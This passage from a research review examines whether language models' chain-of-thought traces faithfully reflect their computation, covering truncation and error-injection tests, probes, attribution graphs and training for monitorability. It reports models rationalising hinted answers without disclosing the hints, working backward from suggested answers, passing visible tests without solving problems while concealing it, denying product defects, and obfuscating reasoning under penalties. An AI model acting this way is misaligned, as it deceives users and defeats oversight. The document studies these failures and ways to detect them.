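Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning traces of an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

In one experiment, each trace was cut off after every sentence in turn, and the model had to answer at that point. In another, a second model replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, and the original model continued from there. Both experiments measured how often the final answer stayed the same. The scores below are 0 if the answer never changes, and they increase the more the answer depends on the reasoning.

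| Test | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Everyday text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

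One algebra problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The original answer was still available and closer to 6%, so the altered sentence affected the choice.

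The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. Reasoning can also affect an answer without improving it. On the logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other test except algebra.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a trace could help regardless of its content. Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, as Wei and colleagues had found with other models. Having another model reword the trace left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models often depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones. In the post *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, they agree with Turpin and colleagues that models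 don't always disclose their reasons, but add that reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a simpler version of the early-answer test on four more recent models. The models solved 100 school word problems, first with reasoning and then by giving only a number. The two answers differed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

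Mehta counts every difference as a sign of faithfulness, even one caused by the answer format or random sampling. The figures for Claude also suggest a fault in the measurement. When Mehta collected five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's rate rose from 27% to 89%. The model writes each trace separately, so the average rate shouldn't depend on how many it writes, and chance is very unlikely to produce such a large jump over 100 problems.

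Even a well-run early-answer test can be misleading. A model that gives the same answer without the trace doesn't need the trace for that answer, but it may still use the trace when it is available. Adding a mistake to the trace tests more directly whether the model uses its reasoning, though a model that corrects the mistake will look as if it had ignored the reasoning.

### Which steps change the outcome

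Cutting or altering a trace forces the model to continue from a text it wouldn't normally have written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids this by leaving the trace intact up to some step, letting the model continue from there 50 times, and counting how often it reaches its original answer. If $s_t$ is the text before step $a_t$, the importance of the step is

$$A_t = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid s_t, a_t) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid s_t)$$

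This applies the idea of advantage from reinforcement learning to a single step instead of a whole attempt.

In one geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had set up the problem incorrectly, and later whether it had misplaced point A. Although the two remarks look equally useful, only the later one changed the chance of reaching the final answer. It raised that chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

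Such steps are rare. The researchers call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard in mathematical solutions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote with its long reasoning mode turned off. The researchers also tested whether other language models could identify these steps from the text. Without special training, even the best did only somewhat better than random guessing.

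Training the judges on examples helped, mainly when the solution was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the solution's answer was wrong, and 8% to 16% when it was right. Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the model often invents its answer in the last step, and a judge can learn to look there. The judges in this study were language models, but Levy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people also failed to identify which steps had caused which.

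A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If a model always evaluates one part of a logical expression correctly, writing that part down doesn't change its chance of success, although it may need the result. For the same reason, a high chance of success at the start doesn't mean the model has already found the answer. With long reasoning turned on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. The researchers describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the estimated chance of success takes into account the reasoning the model is about to write, so a high estimate may only show that this reasoning reliably works.

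In another test with the same method, the researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had blamed the writer, and added a cue suggesting that the writer was not to blame. The model took this view 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In the other 85%, no step changed the expected answer much, even if it mentioned the cue. A model can therefore pass a hint test by acknowledging an influence in a sentence that has little effect on its answer.

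### Working state or explanation

Levy and colleagues think the dispute over faithfulness starts from the wrong description of the text. They regard the written tokens as the working state of a calculation, which they compare to words on a whiteboard. This state has to contain what the model's next pass needs, but it doesn't have to record what earlier passes did, and different calculations can leave the same state behind.

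Their Catalan-number program could, for example, compute two numbers in each pass and write down only the second. It would write 1, 5 and 42, and a reader couldn't tell how it had obtained the numbers in between. They add that even a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve a purpose in the calculation other than the one its words suggest.

This view doesn't establish how often models use words in unusual ways. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may incline models to use words in their ordinary meaning, because any other code would go against the patterns they learned. The rewording results in Lanham and colleagues' experiment fit this suggestion, as do the readable calculations in METR's harder tests. Levy and colleagues' statement that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation is therefore too general if it means that the text is never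 faithful. However, they see a real conflict in using the same tokens to calculate efficiently and to describe the calculation to a reader.

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer, however convincing it sounds. They expect a trace to give the factors that caused the answer and how those factors relate, but not to list every internal operation. By this standard, a trace is misleading if it argues for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, but it may still be useful if it omits a shortcut the model took.

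Barez and colleagues worry that other researchers already rely on traces as explanations. For their 2026 revision, they had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers that use chain of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. The original version used a broader definition and put the share at about 25%. For papers on autonomous systems, the count was 17 out of 27 in the original and 14 out of 37 in the revision. These figures depend on the classifier and the definition, just as faithfulness rates do, but the practice was common by both counts.

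Barez and colleagues disagree with METR less than the titles suggest. They recommend continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring, and METR warns against taking traces at face value. A monitor can often work with an incomplete trace, but a doctor who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on the symptoms or on an irrelevant detail in the patient's file needs the trace to include what actually led to the diagnosis.

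### When different computations behave alike

Suppose a model writes out the carries for 29 + 57 and ends its working with `0 8 6`. An experimenter changes this line to `0 9 6`. If the model then answers 96, it can copy from the trace. If it answers 86, it can calculate the sum directly or detect the error. But neither answer shows whether the model used the trace or a direct calculation in the original run, when both gave 86 and there was no conflict to resolve.

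An edit to the trace that changes the answer also doesn't show that the model and the reader understand the text in the same way. A model using the private code described earlier, in which every digit is written one too high, would respond to an edited digit just as an ordinary model would. Rewording the trace can expose a code that depends on particular phrases, but not this one if the digits stay the same.

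Hint tests have a different limitation, because they cover only influences that an experimenter thought to plant. A model may mention every planted hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and still leave out a habit from its training that no one thought to test.

Researchers can look for some of these hidden influences with probes, which read information from a network's internal vectors. From behaviour alone, they can be reasonably sure what caused an answer only when they have arranged the cause themselves, as METR did by giving models problems they couldn't solve without a clue. METR points out that reading the trace is least useful in these cases, because the researchers already know what happened.

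## Measurements of the model's internal states during reasoning

Researchers with access to a model's weights can study its hidden states as well as its behaviour. Hidden states are the vectors that the network produces at each layer and position, and researchers can record them and look for the final answer, an intermediate result or the influence of a hint.

### Reading and changing hidden states

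A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states. To build a simple one for yes-or-no questions, researchers record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen point for many questions, then subtract the average for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers:

$$w = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{yes}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no})$$

The more closely a new hidden state points in the direction $w$, the more likely the probe is to output "yes". The model never uses the probe, so the probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

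Researchers test for causal effects by changing a hidden state and letting the model continue. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction $w$ to the hidden state $h$, giving $h + \alpha w$. In activation replacement, also called patching, they replace the hidden state with one from a different run.

Probes can sometimes read a value from a model's hidden states even when replacing those states doesn't change the answer as expected. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this with the carries in addition. In 29 + 57, for example, switching the carry from 1 to 0 inside the network should make the model answer 76. Dalton tried such switches on longer sums with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published versions from several stages of its training. Probes could read the carries about equally well before and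 after reinforcement learning. But when Dalton replaced hidden states just before the model worked out a column, the model gave the answer implied by the switched carry in none of 64 test cases. A method that learns which part of a hidden state to swap succeeded in 12.5% of cases with the final version and 1.6% with an early one.

Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread across the network, or that the swaps were made in the wrong places. The model could also have recomputed the original carry from digits it had already written. Swapping the written reasoning had a clearer effect. Every version of the model produced more right answers when given traces from the final version than when given traces from earlier versions.

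### Tracing a computation through features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because the network uses each one for many purposes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate parts of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how the active features contributed to one another and to the next token.

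For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", showing that it had done both steps without writing any reasoning.

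Chen, Plaat and van Stein used features to compare runs with and without a chain of thought. Moving a few features from a run with a chain of thought into a run without one made the right answer more probable in a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but had no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter model.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three short calculations that Claude wrote out:

| Calculation | What Claude writes | What the graph shows |
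|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | The correct root | A calculation of the square root of 64 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A value that it says came from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| The same cosine, after the user suggests 4 as the final answer | 0.8, which it then multiplies by 5 | 4 divided by 5, giving 0.8 |

Claude had no calculator, so it seems to have guessed the cosine in the second case, although the graph could have missed a calculation. In the last case, Claude worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine, even though its written steps go from the cosine to the final answer. The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Claude wrote steps that led to those instead. Claude always got the square root right, whichever answer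 they suggested.

Editing the trace would probably not reveal that Claude had worked backwards. Claude may well use the written 0.8 to reach 4, so changing that number could change the answer without showing where the 0.8 came from.

These cases show that each kind of reasoning can occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They had also expected these particular results. Their method doesn't reveal why Claude attended to the suggested answer.

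### How early the answer can be read

Probes are less detailed than attribution graphs, but researchers can run them on thousands of traces. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to look for the answer before the model had written any reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-option question. They report the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions. For logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

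Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of finding the model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

- A probe read the hidden states. Because probes on single positions performed near chance, this one learned which positions in the trace to weight most heavily.
- The researchers cut off the trace and made the model answer.
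- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace and said whether it had indicated an answer yet.

On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently a method's accuracy and the monitor's rose over the trace. A value near zero means they rose together.

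| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The models often kept writing long after the probe was confident. For R1 on MMLU, stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence and taking the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.) In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times and the probe's confidence did not change.

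These results agree with Lanham and colleagues' truncation tests, in which answers depended less on the trace for MMLU than for algebra. Answers also often depended less on the trace in larger models than in smaller ones. Boppana and colleagues could also read the answer earlier in larger models.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model continues to write without disclosing an answer it is already confident in. The extra text may still be useful, because a model can have a strong first guess and still need to check it. On a question about Python, the probe on R1 reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. Stopping there would have given the wrong answer, because at step 38 the trace turned to Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

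Phrases such as "wait" can also reflect real uncertainty in the model. Steps in which R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 4.5% of steps in its less confident MMLU traces and 2.0% in those with constant high confidence. The abstract's claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large changes in confidence overstates this difference. The researchers also found that changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's output.

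*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) truncates each reasoning trace after every step to find where the answer settles, then trains probes to recognise that point from the model's hidden states in a single run. Stopping where the probes indicated gave better results than always stopping after a fixed share of the trace.

### What an early reading shows

If a probe predicts the final answer from the model's hidden states, those states contain information about that answer. Researchers need to force an early answer to show that the model would give the same answer if stopped, and to steer or replace the hidden states to show that the information affects what the model does. Even then, later text might change the model's answer.

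Cox and colleagues' results show why these claims need separate tests. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could usually answer without it. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a mistake changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The models followed misleading text even though this was the task where the probes were almost perfect and the reasoning added least to accuracy overall.

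Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the probe's direction, which changed answers more often than steering along random directions. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. In other cases, the written premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. However, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model towards that answer directly. In a reasoning model, the researchers had some success predicting the answer but little success changing it.

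A probe may also detect the option a model is about to name rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names an option, its hidden state must contain the information needed to write that name. They used artificial problems with several candidate answers and examined Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states at the token before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. Another, trained to identify the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing.

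Replacing the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's led the model to name the other candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This experiment was exploratory, but it shows that a hidden state can control which name comes next without controlling the final answer.

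On exam questions, the same researchers found the opposite pattern. Using a probe similar to Boppana and colleagues' on Qwen3-8B, they could read the final answer much more easily than the next option mentioned, even before the trace had referred to any option. When the model was wrong, the probe usually gave the model's answer and rarely the correct one, so it was reading the model's choice. The fact that a model is about to name an option therefore can't explain every early reading. The two experiments differed in model, task and probe, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

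### Errors injected into the reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, combined hidden-state measurements with a test of whether models follow mistakes in their own traces. They took traces that had led to right answers and altered one step, for example by changing a number or stating that a wrong option was clearly correct. They then deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could ignore the error, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

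The table shows how often each model ended with a wrong answer after an error.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Errors had more effect on Gemma and Llama in harder tests, and the kind of error does not explain this. Wrong numbers misled Gemma on 3.9% of school problems but 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. On MMLU, where the format and kinds of error were the same across subjects, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The distilled model followed fewer errors and didn't show the same steady rise, partly because Jia and Mu kept only its longer traces.

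Some of the difference comes from scoring. Two people who checked a sample judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases scored as following it. In a random sample, they found that the model followed the error in 0% of cases for school problems, 15% for MMLU and 24% for BIG-Bench Hard, which is the same order but a smaller rise than in the original scores.

Jia and Mu conclude that reasoning is "decorative" on easy tasks and "load-bearing" on hard ones. The evidence for "load-bearing" is stronger, because a model that ignores one wrong number may still use the correct steps before it, and a model that can easily recalculate a step can correct a mistake in it instead of following it. The measured difficulty also depends on the model's ability, since Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed more errors.

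Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's hidden states before, at and after the altered step to test whether those states could be used to predict the outcome. The best probe predicted whether an error would lead to a wrong answer with 86% accuracy. Predicting "no" every time would have been right for 72% of all Gemma's continuations. Another probe predicted whether the model would silently ignore the error. Tested against human labels, it beat the constant guess that the model ignores errors by 21 percentage points on MMLU, tied with it on school problems and did 6 points worse on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute the BIG-Bench Hard result to a training sample with too many school problems. The model's behaviour changed clearly with difficulty, but the probe was not reliable enough to track that change across all three tests.

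An earlier version of the probes appeared to be 99.9% accurate at telling the three outcomes apart, but its labels came from keyword rules that partly reflected the kind of error the researchers had inserted. Accuracy fell to 75% when a language model assigned the labels instead. Steering along a single probe direction didn't change the outcome, but steering along eight at once stopped 14 of 57 errors from carrying through.

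### Does the influence fade along the trace?

If a model settles on an answer early, the later steps should matter less. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step, removed the steps after it and measured the model's preference for the right answer at that point. If $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the right answer, their score is

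$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{altered}}}{|m_{\text{intact}}|}$$

A score of 50 means the change halved the margin, and a negative score means the change increased it. On school word problems, the average score was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented categories, Gemma was right 99% of the time and its score was −52, so damaging its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer.

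The researchers report that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the trace and then drops, but their figures only weakly support this as a general rule. By their step counts, only three of nine combinations of model and task peaked within that range, and two peaked at the last step. They also define the turning point as the step with the highest average score, so every later step has to score lower. They acknowledge that, because they remove the remaining steps, a low score may only mean that the earlier steps were already enough.

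Jia and Mu found a different pattern from Ye, Wong and colleagues. Errors a quarter of the way through a trace led to wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Jia and Mu's models kept writing after the error, so an early error could affect more steps, whereas Ye, Wong and colleagues measured the answer immediately. The two studies measure different kinds of influence, and neither establishes a fixed point after which reasoning stops affecting the answer.

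Ye, Wong and colleagues also report a clear case in which a model's hidden states contained relevant information but its answers were wrong. In a task about closing brackets in the right order, a probe on Gemma's hidden states correctly identified the number of open brackets 82% of the time, but Gemma got none of the answers right.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from the inside

Probes may help where the text leaves something out. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and kept the traces that did not mention the hint. When a model gave the hinted answer, the task was to decide whether it would have given that answer without the hint. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the trace did this better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full text, and a probe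 used before the model wrote anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano. This supports the finding from hint tests that a trace can omit what changed the answer, though GPT-5-nano is a small model and a stronger monitor might do better.

The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, probe accuracy at one layer was 99% at the start of the trace, fell close to chance in the middle and returned to 95% near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt throughout, so the model could still access it. With Qwen and Gemma, the probes could also identify the hinted option at the end when the model had not followed the hint. A useful detector therefore has to identify whether the hint changed the answer, not just whether the model's hidden states contain it.

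Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS that follows hidden states across layers and through the trace. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect the network's last layer, at the same position and later ones. For layer $\ell$ and last layer $L$, this is

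$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the network's usual output step gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write. VERITAS compares these words in traces labelled faithful and unfaithful, then trains a simple classifier on the differences. In faithful traces, words related to the question's context remained prominent, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful traces, the context words disappeared early and gave way to words about explaining and reporting.

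Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 75% balanced accuracy on traces from a Qwen3 model and 74% on traces from Llama 3.1. The best competing method averaged 66% and 64%, and guessing gives 50%. On the Qwen3 traces, a language model that judged the text scored between 44% and 67%, depending on the dataset. An early-answer test, which is a standard outside test of faithfulness, scored between 51% and 72%, so it often disagreed with the labels.

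VERITAS learns differences between labeled traces but doesn't test whether those differences cause unfaithful reasoning. Like Jia and Mu's probes, it depends on the quality of its labels.

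## Experiments that train models to reason more faithfully

A model can earn an outcome reward without using its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of automatically checked puzzle. They tested whether the answer depended on the trace by cutting the trace off after each token, much as Lanham and colleagues had done after each sentence. Dependence on the trace fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it was close to zero by the end. On 17 tasks, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the trace alone.

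Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well, so it apparently could learn those tasks without writing out its reasoning. Briefly training the model to imitate good reasoning traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

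Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative without changing the model's behaviour. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training on the final output alone can have a similar effect.

### Splitting the reward in two

One way to predict the effect of a reward is to separate the part that depends on the output $o$ from the part that depends only on the trace $z$:

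$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{text}}(z)$$

The two parts can agree, be independent or conflict. Suppose a model earns a reward for correctly adding two numbers that are too long to add without writing down the carries.

| Extra reward on the text | Relation to the output reward | Expected effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each correct carry, as in process supervision | They agree, because correct carries lead to the right sum | Unchanged or better |
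| Points for writing in capital letters | They are independent, because the model can still write its carries | Unchanged |
| A penalty whenever a reader can find a carry | They conflict, because the model needs the carries | Worse |

Researchers tested this framework on a coding task and a coin-flip tracking task. Monitorability collapsed when the two rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why researchers found no loss of monitorability in some earlier experiments that put pressure on the reasoning.

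The framework assumes that the trace starts out transparent and that the important computation happens in the text. It doesn't explain Yu and colleagues' results, because their main experiments had no text reward to create a conflict. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also saw traces become less informative under a task reward alone, in two of three settings where the automatic checker had a loophole. Avoiding conflict therefore doesn't always keep traces informative.

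### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues proposed rewarding the mutual information between trace and output, which is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the question:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = H(O \mid X) - H(O \mid X, Z)$$

Here $X$ is the question, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To estimate it, they use the group of attempts that GRPO already collects for each question. Attempt $i$ gets the reward

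$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

The first term is high if the output was likely after the attempt's own trace, and the second is high if the output was just as likely after the other traces. Dividing by the output's length, $|o_i|$, removes the incentive to write longer outputs. The table shows the reward for a one-token answer, A or B, in a group of four attempts.

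| Probability of A after each trace | Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Either answer, after any trace | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | A after the first trace | ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | B after the first trace | ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | Either answer, after any trace | 0 |

After the first trace in the middle rows, the model answers A nine times in ten, so the trace's average reward is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37, which is also the mutual information for the group. The formula doesn't involve the correct answer, so a wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one if the trace predicts it. In the last row, every trace leads to the same answer, so even an excellent trace gets zero reward.

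Anwar and colleagues proved that a monitor can gain from the trace only if this quantity is above zero. A positive value isn't sufficient, because the information may be irrelevant to the monitor, such as a program's variable names, or the monitor may be unable to read it. When the researchers added the new reward to training that already included a monitor's verdict, monitor accuracy stayed high in coding and mathematics, close to the level they got by rewarding the monitor's accuracy against true labels. The benefit was less clear when the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language.

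Their follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), uses mutual information in a separate training stage, with no task reward and no monitor. It caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also adds a constraint to discourage private codes. For example, a model could raise its mutual information by starting every trace that leads to A with one harmless word and every trace that leads to B with another. The constraint limits how far the model's output after a given trace can drift from what the starting model would have written there, which makes a new code harder to learn, though not impossible.

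One experiment started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that usually passed the visible tests in a coding task without solving the problem. Its reasoning traces rarely revealed this. For comparison, the researchers also trained some copies with a reward for longer traces and others without the constraint.

| Training | Passed without solving | Solved | Share of such passes the monitor caught | False alarms |
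|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Mutual information, no constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cases. Much of the gain came from the model beginning to write traces from which the starting model would already have produced correct code, so it solved more problems and had less to conceal.

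In another test, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-service agent that had learned from training documents to deny product defects. The method reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of responses about defective products, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

Anwar and colleagues also tried to restore reasoning that a length penalty had compressed. On graduate-level science questions, their method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. However, the penalty had only lowered monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, and a simple reward for length was competitive with their method.

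The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had monitors predict from partial traces whether the model's response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy rose by about 5 to 11 percentage points, although the traces became shorter. Removing copies of the answer from the traces hardly affected the results.

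However, a trace can predict the output without influencing it. Cutting the trace short changed the outcome more after training than before in the coding and customer-service tests, but not on the harmful requests. The researchers also counted traces with at least one consequential step, using the same ten-point standard as *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. On questions about personal conflicts that included a cue towards one answer, the share of such traces rose from 24% to 32%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the traces had become about twice as long. The evidence that the traces became better predictors is stronger than the evidence that the models came to rely on them.

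### Changing the update instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues, who define faithfulness by whether information reaches the answer through the trace, tried to train for that directly. They left the attempts and rewards of GRPO as they were and changed only how the weights learn from them. They tested four changes:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the question while the training program computes the update.
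- The gradient mask leaves that computation alone but blocks the learning signal along the same connections.
- The CoT gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- FACT, an adversarial method, disturbs the internal vectors of the question during the update, which makes shortcuts from question to answer less dependable.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. During ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its traces seldom contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear more often. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that works out the answer itself will also write the hinted number whenever the hint is right. The researchers therefore altered the hint in either the question or the trace. After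 ordinary training, altering it in the question affected the answer more. With the two masks and the CoT gradient, altering it in the trace had at least about as much effect.

In the second, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and could earn the full reward by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests. Models learned this shortcut under every training method, and only about 32% of the programs written by the 4-billion-parameter model passed hidden tests. Models trained in the ordinary way or with the gradient mask almost never showed the shortcut in their traces, while models trained with the other three methods showed it much more often. The pattern was the same for a 12-billion-parameter model.

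In the most useful test for general training, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics, with no hints or shortcuts, and added wrong hints only afterwards. The model trained with the CoT gradient matched the ordinarily trained model in accuracy and followed wrong hints about as often. But of the traces in which it followed a wrong hint, about 90% reflected the hint by the researchers' looser measure, whereas that rate fell over the course of ordinary training.

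### Training behaviour and stated reasons to match

A model's reasons also imply something about how it would answer other questions. If it recommends a loan because of the applicant's income, a much lower income should change the recommendation and a different surname should not. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training on such relations. For two related inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, training would raise

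$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

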